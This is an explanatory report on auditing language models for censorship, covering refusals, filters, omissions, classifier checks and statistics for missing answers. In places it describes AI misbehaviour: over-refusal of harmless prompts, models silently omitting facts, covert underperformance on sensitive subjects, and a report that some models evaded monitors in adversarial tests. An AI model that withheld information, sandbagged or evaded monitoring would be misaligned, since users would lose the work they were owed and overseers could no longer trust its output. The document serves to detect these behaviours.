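The researchers trust their own classifier more. It was right on 98.7% of held-out examples, agreed with people on 95 of 100 random replies, and was right 91% of the time when two people checked more than 12,000 of its decisions. But much of its training data paired replies to hateful or dangerous prompts with replies to harmless remarks, such as one about sunny weather. A classifier could score well on such data just by recognising sensitive subjects. This one seems to have learned more than that, because it flagged only 13% of the replies from WizardLM, an uncensored model that received the same kinds of prompt.

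The bigger problem is that Lipphardt and colleagues count a reply as moderation if the model does not go along with a user's hateful view. In one reply that only the new classifier flagged, Gemini disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and gave its reasons. An auditor looking for withheld conclusions would call that an answer. Much of the gap between 16% and 54% may therefore consist of replies that withhold nothing.

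Comparisons under a single definition are more informative. Hard and soft moderation together affected 17% of replies on politics and 53% of those on hate speech. Zulu prompts had the highest rate of soft moderation (24.9%, compared with 14.3% for German), and German prompts had the highest rate of outright refusal (13.3%). The researchers suggest that models are more cautious in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text, but a classifier that mislabels Zulu replies could produce a similar difference.

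Russia had the highest overall rate of any location, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues mention regulation and culture as possible reasons, but the mix of models alone may explain it. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable from Russia, so the Russian figure comes only from DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It therefore includes the model with the highest rate, Claude (38.4%), but not the one with the lowest, GPT-4.1 (20.6%).

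This problem doesn't affect comparisons within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics over 50% of the time when the request came from India, about 35% when it came from Germany and about 29% when it came from Brazil. A firm with offices in several countries should therefore run its audit from each country.

Differences between models were larger still. On statements about sexuality in the German collection, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate was 54.4% and GPT-4.1's was 6.9%. Moderated replies were also shorter, with a median of 398 characters compared with 906 for unmoderated ones, so length is a warning sign that is easy to check. The firm could send unusually short briefings to an analyst first, but a long briefing can still leave out the president's family.

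### Three places where a request can stop

Because many providers filter both requests and replies, a request can stop in three places.

| Where it stops | What a deployer sees through a developer interface | What a user sees on a chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's input filter | An error code or special stop reason, often with no text | A pop-up or stock message |
| The model itself | Ordinary text, usually worded differently each time | The same kind of text |
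| Output filter | A block code, or an answer that breaks off | An answer that appears and then gives way to an error message |

Jordan used the codes that providers return to separate these cases. In August 2026, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 7,664 prompts from public test sets. Anthropic's filter stopped 794 of the prompts to Opus 5 before or during generation, about as many as the 790 that the model itself refused. Of the blocked prompts, 517 were labelled harmless in the test sets. The other models had far fewer blocks: 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. Output filters stopped only four replies in total.

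The firm should log these codes with every reply. If a filter is the cause, the provider may offer a setting that changes the filter, or the same model may be available elsewhere without it. Neither option will help if the cause is the model itself.

In the same data, the older over-refusal tests, which use harmless prompts that look dangerous, now barely distinguish between models. The six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, or one to seven prompts, and none refused more than 1.7% of those in OKTest. The newer FalseReject still separates the models, with refusal rates from 15.2% to 45.2%.

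A good score on XSTest also doesn't show that a model will give verdicts when asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only one XSTest prompt in 250. But when Jordan asked it for negative opinions about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years, it gave the requested opinion only 25% of the time. These 60 questions were unusually difficult, because Jordan had kept only those that Opus 5 sometimes refused. Most of the refusals that Jordan examined cited a lack of evidence, which may be a good reason not to give such an opinion.

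Chat websites hide the codes, but the traffic between the service and the user's browser can show where a request stopped. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined this traffic for five Chinese chat services. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each, and found blocks on the question, on the answer and during web search. Blocks on questions were very consistent, while blocks on answers were much less so. Sometimes the browser had received nearly the whole answer before an error message replaced it. The model had produced the content in those cases, so something other than its training kept the answer from the user.

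A block at the search stage could be harder to notice. If the block removes a document before the model can use it, the reader may get an answer that looks complete but is missing relevant information from that document.

Deployers who can run a model themselves can also compare its answers with those it gives through the company's interface. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and found soft moderation in 26.8% of cases through the interface and 23.2% locally. These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract reverses them. The gap was much wider for statements about religion in China, at 41.4% through the interface and about 24% locally. An extra filter or hidden instruction in the online service is a plausible cause.

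If the provider returns no useful codes, repeated wording can suggest that a refusal came from a filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) treats a refusal as canned if the same words appear in reply to clearly different questions. It attributes canned messages and error codes to filters, and varied refusals to the model's training.

This rule can fail because some models learn a fixed refusal. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models often refused with a template. Repeating one question also can't replace asking different ones. When Jordan repeated requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% of the pairs of replies to the same request matched exactly, including ordinary answers.

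Noels and colleagues applied their scheme to 14 models from the US, China, Russia, France and Israel, including a version of Gemini with its default safety filters on. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages the model supported. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals, which the researchers call "hard censorship" without implying that anyone intended it.

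The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, and some of their refusals were canned. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini with its default filters refused most often about people from the US and other developed countries, frequently by returning error codes. Some refusals cited only a lack of knowledge about the person, so not every refusal should be read as political.

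### Measuring omissions with a list of facts

To measure omissions, the firm needs to know what a full answer would contain. Before reading any replies, the analysts list the facts that a good briefing on the port should include, with a source for each. Every fact has to be specific enough to check. "The president's family owns the operator" works, but "corruption" doesn't, because two analysts could disagree about whether a vague sentence covers it.

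They then mark each fact in each reply as stated, hinted at, missing or contradicted. Hints need their own mark because a phrase like "the operator has links to the political elite" may be the closest the model ever comes to stating the fact.

One missing fact is weak evidence, since every briefing has to leave something out. The firm can again use a matched pair of requests, attaching the same file about a port to both and changing only the country. It might collect 100 briefings for each version.

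| Fact in the file | Stated, comparison country | Stated, country with the port |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the operating company | 90 | 84 |
| Yearly cargo | 71 | 66 |
| Length of the contract | 52 | 47 |
| No tender | 63 | 55 |
| President's family owns the operator | 66 | 3 |

The briefings on the country with the port contain a little less of everything, perhaps because they are shorter. To allow for this, let $g_j$ be the gap for fact $j$ and $\bar g$ the average gap for the facts that nobody would find sensitive. The selective part of the omission is

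$$g_j - \bar g$$

The average gap for the company's name, the cargo and the contract's length is about 5 points. The gap for the family's ownership is 63 points, so about 58 of them need another explanation. The selective gap for the missing tender is only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. The file included the family's ownership, so the model can't have left it out for lack of information.

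Noels and colleagues measured omissions, which they called soft censorship, on a much larger scale. They had no outside list of facts for 2,371 people, so they built one from the models' replies. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label whether each description presented the person as advancing or harming the UN's development goals and human rights, and as committing or fighting international crimes such as genocide. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a particular crime, they counted its absence from another model's description as an omission.

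In English, 310 people in the group from developed countries other than the US had at least one agreed accusation against them. GPT-4o left out an agreed accusation for 9% of them. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to omit more than the other models, but they also wrote shorter answers, and the researchers did not adjust for length.

Wenxiaoyan shows why an audit of censorship should measure both refusals and omissions. It seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look quite open. The evidence is thin, though, because only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had an agreed accusation.

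That small number may partly result from the method. Three of the 14 models are Chinese. If all three omit an accusation and the other 11 mention it, the agreement is 79%, just below the cut-off, and the accusation is left off the list. The method can therefore miss an omission because every Chinese model makes it. Noels and colleagues point out that the opposite error is also possible, because a mostly Western panel may produce a list that includes facts or judgements other models' answers can reasonably omit. The firm can avoid both problems by taking its list from court records, audits and election observers' reports.

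### Safe completions

Some developers now train models to give partial help. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed safe completions, which Li and colleagues describe as addressing the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. For most users, this is better than a simple refusal. Someone who asks how to make a dangerous gas by mixing cleaning products might learn which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident, but not how to produce more of the gas.

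When training rewards refusals, a model's limits appear in the text. They are harder to see when training instead scores each reply on how helpful it is and whether it contains anything harmful. A reply that leaves out a dangerous detail is equally safe whether or not it says so. Unless the developer also rewards saying so, the model has no incentive to do it, and raters may find the smoother reply more helpful. The model can then learn to leave the detail out without telling the reader.

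An auditor who counts only refusals could mistake a shift from refusing to omitting for greater openness. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions about a port and names the port operator's owner in the other 70 replies. After an update, it refuses five, leaves out the owner in 25 and names the owner in 70. The refusal rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, but the model names the owner no more often than before.

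Partial help is already common. In Li and colleagues' study, 39% of refusals also gave some safer information or advice. The safe-completions proposal concerns harmful requests, and there is no evidence here that OpenAI applies it to political verdicts. But a model that has learned to leave out one kind of detail while still answering might do the same with others, so the firm should repeat both the fact-list test and the refusal test after any update.

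### Covert underperformance

A model could also do worse work on some subjects without omitting a particular fact or mentioning a limit. Suppose the firm gives its model hard research tasks, such as tracing a company's owners through hundreds of pages of invented filings, and grades each step. The filings are identical except for the country's name. The model completes 16% of the steps for the comparison country and 10% for the country with the port.

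Even a careful reader would struggle to notice this from a single attempt, because the model fails most of the steps for both countries and one more failure looks ordinary. The constraint appears only as a difference between the two countries' failure rates. If the steps were independent, the firm would need to grade roughly 490 steps for each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

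An automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might catch the model holding back, but such monitors are fallible. OpenAI (2026) reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that Astra-class models could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the models to evade monitoring.

An open refusal would be better for the firm, which could then give the work to an analyst. Ordinary briefings can have the same problem, if those on one country have fewer sources and weaker reasoning than the others.

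A list of facts would catch only part of such a difference in quality. The firm can take briefings based on the same invented file, replace the country's name in each with a neutral label, and have its analysts grade them without knowing which country they are reading about.

### Checking the classifier

With thousands of replies, the firm will need a language model to do most of the labelling. To check this classifier, the analysts should label a sample by hand without seeing its labels. A purely random sample may contain very few omissions, so it is better to draw, say, 100 replies that the classifier flagged and 100 that it passed as complete, since the second group is where any omissions it missed will be.

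Jordan checked 100 replies in this way, choosing more of the types a judge was likely to get wrong. The two automatic judges agreed on 89 of them, and matched the human label on 81 of those 89. In seven of the eight errors, the judges called a reply a refusal when the human label was an answer.

Simple agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. If four replies in 100 contain an omission, a classifier that never reports one will still agree with the analyst 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

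$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the classifier that never reports an omission gets 0.

Li and colleagues calculated kappa for each of their labels. Two people agreed perfectly on whether a reply did the task and on the reason it gave. GPT-5.5, their automatic judge, agreed with the human labels 95% of the time on whether a reply did the task (kappa 0.86), but only 83% of the time on whether a refusal contained useful alternative help (kappa 0.61). Automatic tracking of safe completions may therefore be unreliable.

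A second judge from another developer can reveal labels that depend on who applies them. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, it found only six of the 20 replies in which people saw the model recommending a morally better course of action. The firm should read the replies on which its judges disagree, since these tend to be the borderline cases. How it counts them can greatly change the result. Jordan estimated how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals of harmless or controversial prompts were unstable, meaning that the model sometimes answered the same prompt. The share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how disputed labels were treated.

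Two judges can also make the same errors. Lipphardt and colleagues think that Gemini and ChatGPT overlook cautious replies because they write cautiously themselves. A judge may also fail to return a label. In Li and colleagues' study the judge declined to classify 0.5% of replies, and Jordan found that Gemini's safety filter sometimes returned an empty label without an error. The firm should log these cases and have a person label them.

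Some mistakes are common enough to include as examples in the judge's instructions. When Noels and colleagues asked models to describe Michael Collins, Gemini asked in effect whether the user meant the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut, and the judge marked this as a refusal. A correction can also look like a refusal. If someone asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer, Jordan's instructions count "none" as an answer because it gives the user the correct information. A judge may make the opposite error with official narratives, accepting confident, detailed praise of the port's management as a complete reply.

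Finally, the firm should measure the classifier's errors separately for each country. Suppose the model leaves out the family's ownership in 40% of briefings on each country, but the classifier catches 90% of these omissions for one country and 70% for the other. The firm would then report rates of 36% and 28%, and the difference would come entirely from the classifier's errors. The firm can correct these figures using the error rates from the hand-labelled samples.

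## Estimating rates when answers are missing

Once every reply has a label, the firm can calculate rates, such as how often the model judges a government favourably. Refusals contain no verdict. The easiest approach is to drop them and count the rest, but this is safe only if the missing answers resemble the ones that remain. Economists often drop incomplete observations too. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 40% of papers in top economics journals report missing data, and that about 70% of those drop the affected observations.

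### Missing at random and missing not at random

Suppose the firm asks 100 questions about a government, and the model would give 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable verdicts if it never refused. If it refuses ten of each, half of the remaining 80 verdicts are favourable, so dropping the refusals doesn't change the estimate. But if it refuses five of the favourable and 35 of the unfavourable, 45 of the remaining 60 are favourable, and the firm would report 75% instead of 50%.

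Let $Y$ be the verdict, let $R$ equal 1 if the model gives it and 0 if it refuses, and let $X$ be what the firm knows about the prompt. The verdicts are missing at random if

$$P(R=1 \mid Y, X) = P(R=1 \mid X)$$

The model may still refuse some prompts more often than others. For example, it might refuse half of all questions about coups and 5% of those about budgets. The firm can account for this by estimating the favourable share separately for each topic, then weighting the two estimates by how many questions it asked about each.

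The verdicts are missing not at random if refusal depends on the verdict even among prompts with the same $X$. Chen and colleagues give the example of surveys where people with very low or very high earnings are the least likely to report them. A model could easily withhold damaging verdicts in the same way if its raters disliked them. We can't tell from the replies whether it does, because we would need to see the missing verdicts.

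A survey respondent who won't disclose their earnings still has earnings, but a model that refuses to answer may not have formed a verdict. The missing verdict is therefore a hypothetical one, which the model would have written if it had answered. The firm's analysts don't need it if they only want to know how many of their requests will produce a favourable verdict, because they can count every refusal as a request that didn't. They do need it to find out whether the model is refusing when its answer would have been critical.

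### A bias audit that discarded its main finding

Researchers who study bias in language models often discard refusals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves them out of its main analysis. But it reports how many there were and repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to the same item.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what this step can remove. The researchers wrote 60 prompts about people with various mental health conditions, half about Americans and half about North Koreans. The prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person or working with them. Three small open models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each answered two versions of every prompt, giving 360 replies. A second set of 360 replies came from prompts about what should be done for such people, such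 as how to allocate housing assistance or tasks at work.

All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15 (95% interval 1.52 to 3.31). In the second, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07). A standard audit would have deleted all 154 refusals before measuring anything.

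Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the replies with seven instruments. Three were conventional tools: the word lists Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, and toxic-bert, a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four were language models acting as judges. The table shows the ratio of measured bias in replies about North Koreans to that in replies about Americans, for the four of the seven instruments where this ratio is informative.

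| Instrument | First set, answers only | First set, with refusals | Second set, answers only | Second set, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | – | – |

Including the refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look better on every instrument except HurtLex, even though the models refused to answer about them far more often. In the first set, the three models answered in 137 of 180 replies about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans. An instrument that rates every refusal as unbiased adds more unbiased replies to the North Korean group, which multiplies the ratio by 137/160, or 0.86. This alone would lower the Llama judge's ratio from 2.38 to 2.04, almost exactly what the researchers found.

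HurtLex's ratios moved the other way because it splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. Without that entry, its ratios with refusals included were 0.77 and 0.97. Of the remaining instruments, toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and two Gemma judges flagged most replies of any kind.

A better judge probably wouldn't solve this. The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of those it gave the refusal itself as the reason. But it read one reply at a time, so it could not detect that one nationality got more refusals than the other. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the results for the answers, and counting separately the replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In the first set, these replies made up 28 of 160 answers about Americans and eight of 137 about North Koreans, the opposite pattern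 to the refusals.

The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, because it comes from one small model and prompts about North Korea may trigger refusals related to sanctions. Deleting refusals is a problem whatever the size of the gap.

### Worst-case bounds

The refusal rate shows readers how much is missing, and the firm can also calculate how much the missing verdicts could change the result. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a method that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. The method assumes nothing about why the data are missing. It calculates the result twice, first giving every missing case the lowest possible value and then the highest.

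If the model refuses a share $m$ of the questions, and a share $q$ of its answers are favourable, then the favourable share $\theta$ of all verdicts satisfies

$$q(1-m) \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; q(1-m) + m$$

Suppose the model refuses 34% of 1,000 questions, the average rate at which the Oversight Board's ten models refused critical requests about restrictive jurisdictions. Of the 660 answers, 396 (60%) are favourable. The favourable share of all 1,000 is then 39.6% if every refusal hides an unfavourable verdict, and 73.6% if every refusal hides a favourable one. The width of this range equals the refusal rate. Sampling error widens the range to about 37% to 76%, and asking more questions would reduce only that added width.

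Comparisons between countries are even less certain. If the model refuses only 14% of questions about another country, and 60% of the answers it gives are also favourable, the range for that country is 51.6% to 65.6%. Its true rate could then be anywhere from 26 points higher than the first country's to 22 points lower. An audit that dropped refusals would have reported no difference. Replacing each refusal with the most common answer would have given 73.6% for the first country, the top of its range.

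The bounds can still support a conclusion when refusals are rare. If the model refuses 5% of questions and 90% of its answers are favourable, the true share of favourable verdicts is between 85.5% and 90.5%. With more refusals, the firm can work out what it would have to assume about the hidden verdicts to reach a particular conclusion. In the example with 34% refusals, most verdicts are favourable if at least 31% of the hidden ones are. If the analysts have a view on whether that is plausible, they can state it openly.

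### Selection models

To get a single estimate instead of a range, the firm has to assume something about how the refusals arise. The economist James Heckman proposed the best-known approach in 1979. It uses one equation for the answer and another for whether the answer appears. If $Y$ is now a score for how harshly a briefing judges a government, the equations are

$$Y = x\beta + u, \qquad R = 1 \ \text{ when } \ z\gamma + v > 0$$

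Here $x$ and $z$ describe the prompt, and $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that affects the score and the decision to answer. If $u$ and $v$ are correlated, the visible scores are a biased sample. Heckman assumed that the two follow a joint normal distribution, in which case the average visible score is

$$E[Y \mid R=1] = x\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(z\gamma)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $u$, and $\lambda$ is a known function that shrinks towards zero as an answer becomes more certain. The last term is the bias, so the firm could estimate it and subtract it.

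For this to work reliably, $z$ has to include something that affects whether an answer appears but not what the answer is. For example, suppose the organisers of a survey assign interviewers at random. Brusque interviewers get answers from 60% of people, who earn £30,000 on average, and friendly ones get answers from 80%, who earn £32,000. Friendliness doesn't change anyone's earnings, so the difference must come from the extra 20% who answered only a friendly interviewer. Their average earnings must be $(0.8 \times 32 - 0.6 \times 30)/0.2 = 38$ thousand pounds. Reluctant people apparently earn more, and the model extends this trend to those who never answered. Without a variable like friendliness, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality, which the firm cannot check for the hidden scores.

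An audit has no obvious equivalent of the friendly interviewer. Adding an alarming word to a prompt may cause more refusals, but it may also change the answers the model does give. Changing the language or the system prompt has the same problem. Switching off a provider's optional output filter comes closer, because it changes which replies arrive without changing what the model writes. However, it reveals only the answers the filter was blocking, not those the model refused to give.

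Chance variation in refusals is probably the best candidate. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied logs of conversations with 15 models and found that the same model sometimes refused a prompt but answered a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation, which the logs record whether or not the model refuses. An auditor's problem is harder because the outcome is the answer itself, but repeating the refused prompts can still recover some of the missing answers.

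Suppose the firm sends each of its 340 refused prompts ten more times. It gets at least one answer to 200 of them, and 60 of these prompts lead to a favourable verdict. The other 140 are refused every time. The firm now has 456 favourable verdicts (396 + 60), so the bounds narrow from 39.6%–73.6% to 45.6%–59.6%. This assumes that chance refusals of a given prompt don't depend on the verdict that would have followed. That is reasonable for a model that refuses straight away, but less so for a reasoning model, which might reach a damaging verdict and then refuse because of it.

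Repeating a prompt helps least with the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in Kireyev's data, and for nearly half of the prompts the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%. Kireyev left the model out of the main results because so little of the variation came from chance.

### Shadow variables

Chen and colleagues use a different kind of extra information, called a shadow variable. This is a measurement $F$ that is available for every case and is related to the missing answer. It must tell us nothing more about whether the answer is missing once we know the answer itself and the other recorded facts:

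$$F \perp R \mid Y, X$$

Their main example is customer service. Many customers don't rate their conversations, but the company keeps the transcripts, and a language model can judge from a transcript whether the problem was solved. If customers decide whether to leave a rating because of how satisfied they are, that judgement meets the condition, even if it doesn't predict the rating accurately.

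In the firm's audit, $F$ could be another model's verdict on the same prompt. Suppose this second model gives a favourable verdict on 75% of the prompts that the first model answered favourably and on 25% of those it answered unfavourably. Among the 340 prompts that the first model refused, the second is favourable on 35%. Under the condition, the rates of 75% and 25% also hold for the refused prompts. If $h$ is the hidden favourable share, then

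$$0.75h + 0.25(1-h) = 0.35$$

so $h$ is 0.2. About 68 of the 340 refusals hide a favourable verdict, and the overall share is 46.4%, compared with the 60% that the firm would get by dropping the refusals.

This example gives an exact figure because each verdict has only two possible values. Older shadow-variable methods required enough information to give an exact figure. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement, so they call their measurements "weak" shadow variables. If the first model gave scores from 1 to 5 and the second gave only yes or no, many hidden patterns could fit the data. Their method finds the lowest and highest averages among those patterns.

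The researchers tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, each with a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. They hid some ratings by having language models play customers deciding whether to respond. Using a shadow variable narrowed the range for the average rating by 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The middle of the range was typically within 0.06 of the true average. Judging as a neutral auditor gave narrower ranges than trying to imitate the particular customer. Imitation also risks picking up traits, such as talkativeness, that affect whether a customer responds.

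This is encouraging, but the condition is harder to defend for refusals. A customer doesn't see the language model's judgement, whereas the audited model reads the same prompt as the second model. Evidence that looks damning could make the second model's verdict less favourable and also make the audited model refuse, whatever verdict it would have reached. In the example, suppose the second model's favourable rates on the refused prompts are really 65% and 15%. The hidden favourable share is then 40% instead of 20%, and the overall share is 53.2%. Chen and colleagues show how to widen the range in proportion to how far the condition might fail. The firm should do this and treat the result as a plausible range inside the worst-case bounds.

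### Correcting for classifier errors

All of these estimates assume that the labels are right. In Kashif and colleagues' second set, Llama refused 58 North Korean prompts and 33 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. Twenty of the North Korean refusals used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Until the researchers adjusted their filter, it recognised only straight apostrophes and treated these 20 refusals as answers. It caught all 33 American refusals, so the measured ratio fell to 1.15.

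A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of other replies it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate includes the real cases it finds and the other replies it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

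Suppose a classifier flags omissions in 31% of briefings on the country with the port, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is $(0.31 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.26/0.65$, or 40%. Sometimes the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, observed a rate of 26.1% and corrected it to 26.5%.

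The firm needs separate error rates for each country because the apostrophe filter's sensitivity was 66% for North Korean prompts and 100% for American ones. Correcting each group with its own figure restores the true ratio of 1.76. Correcting both with the average sensitivity of 78% raises both rates but leaves the ratio at 1.15. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that shared error rates can even reverse a comparison. In a test on biology questions, using shared rates made the more accurate of two models appear less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

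Fiedler also warns about small values of the denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The denominator is zero for a classifier that guesses at random, and as the denominator approaches zero, small errors in the numerator become large errors in the result. Small errors in specificity also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of briefings contain an omission, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity will flag 6.8% of all briefings. If the firm believes that specificity is 95%, the corrected rate will be 2.2%, more than double the true rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant people, avoided this problem by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases.

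No correction can help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with an AI agent in which this happened. Elsewhere in that study, the automatic judge caught only about a fifth of known types of problem, so a rate of zero was weak evidence that problems were absent.

To calculate sensitivity from its hand-labelled sample, the firm also needs to weight each briefing by the number it represents. Suppose the classifier flagged 3,100 of 10,000 briefings, and the analysts checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They found omissions in 90 of the flagged briefings and 17 of the unflagged ones. Each flagged briefing in the sample represents 31 briefings, and each unflagged one represents 69. So about 2,790 flagged briefings and 1,173 unflagged ones have omissions, which makes sensitivity about 70%. Without the weights, it would come out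 as 90/107, or 84%. The weighted totals also give the true rate, about 40%, without the formula. The formula becomes useful when the firm applies the same classifier to later briefings that nobody has checked.

Error rates estimated from small samples are uncertain too. If the 70% came from only 40 real omissions, the true sensitivity could easily be between 56% and 84%, and the corrected rate between 33% and 51%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this by repeatedly redrawing both the papers in its sample and the classifier's error rates, and recalculating the corrected rate each time.

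Agreement among several automatic judges cannot replace hand labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without outside information on the judges' accuracy, their labels are compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%, because the judges may share the same errors. Even minimum values for accuracy narrow this range. If the firm knows only that sensitivity is at least 70% and specificity at least 90%, an observed rate of 31% means the true rate is between 23% and 44%.

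### What zero sightings prove

The calculation that gave 14 replies for conclusion C also works in reverse, when the firm looks for something and never finds it. If none of $n$ independent replies contains it, its rate could still reasonably be as high as about $3/n$.

| Replies without a sighting | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

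With no refusals in 300 requests, the firm can be 95% confident that the refusal rate is below about 1%. If its analysts make 10,000 such requests a year, they could still get up to about 100 refusals.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompts the firm tested. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on another set without some assumption linking the two. Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Results from three hundred questions about elections are weak evidence of how the model treats questions on port contracts. If the firm wants a limit that applies to its analysts' work, it should draw its prompts at random from their past requests.

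The upper limit also depends on how many omissions the classifier catches. If it catches only 70%, no flags in 300 briefings means an upper limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%. Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the behaviour, as a positive control. The firm could instruct a model to leave out who owns the port and check that its test detects the omission.

### How many prompts to send

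To compare two refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the firm needs approximately this many independent prompts in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 14% and 34%, the Oversight Board's averages, this comes to about 70 prompts per group. Smaller differences require many more prompts, for example about 240 per group to distinguish 14% from 24%.

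Matched pairs can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the model refuses both prompts in 13% of pairs, only the prompt about the restrictive country in 21%, and only the other prompt in 1%. The overall refusal rates are still 34% and 14%, but about 40 pairs are enough to detect the difference, because the two prompts in a pair share most of the features that might cause a refusal.

Sending one prompt 70 times doesn't count as 70 prompts. It gives a good estimate of how often the model refuses that prompt, but almost no information about others. If the firm sends each prompt $m$ times, and $\rho$ measures how similar the replies to one prompt are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the number of replies is worth only

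$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 14 prompts sent five times each and a $\rho$ of 0.8, the 70 replies are worth about 17. To match 70 independent replies, the firm would need 59 prompts sent five times each, or 295 replies. It would usually do better to write 11 more prompts and send each one once.

Published results don't always allow this adjustment. Kaur notes that Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five replies each, and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful reply. This gives a rate per prompt. A rate per reply would better reflect what users receive, but it can't be calculated because the report omits how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

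Ignoring such groupings can produce false findings. One of Kireyev's estimates looked statistically significant until the analysis allowed for repeated conversations by the same users, which made its standard error 6.55 times as large. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether rewording an instruction changes the verdicts of 25 AI judges. The judges came from only eight developers, and when the researchers grouped them by developer, two of the four tasks no longer showed a clear effect of practical importance. Similarly, 70 prompts about each of two countries can show that the model treats those two differently, but not how it treats repressive countries in general.

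### Testing hundreds of topics

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one case out of 20 when there is no real difference. If the firm tests 400 topics and the model treats all of them evenly, the firm should expect about 20 false alarms. An auditor who publishes only those 20 could make an even-handed model look heavily censored.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a topic is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.000125. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but detecting the difference between 14% and 34% takes about 190 prompts per group instead of 70. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, the Holm correction, for their four main comparisons.

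They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method for their many individual results, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The firm would sort its 400 p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than 0.10/400 times its position in the list. It would accept the topic with that p-value and every topic before it. If 30 topics pass, the firm should expect about three false alarms.

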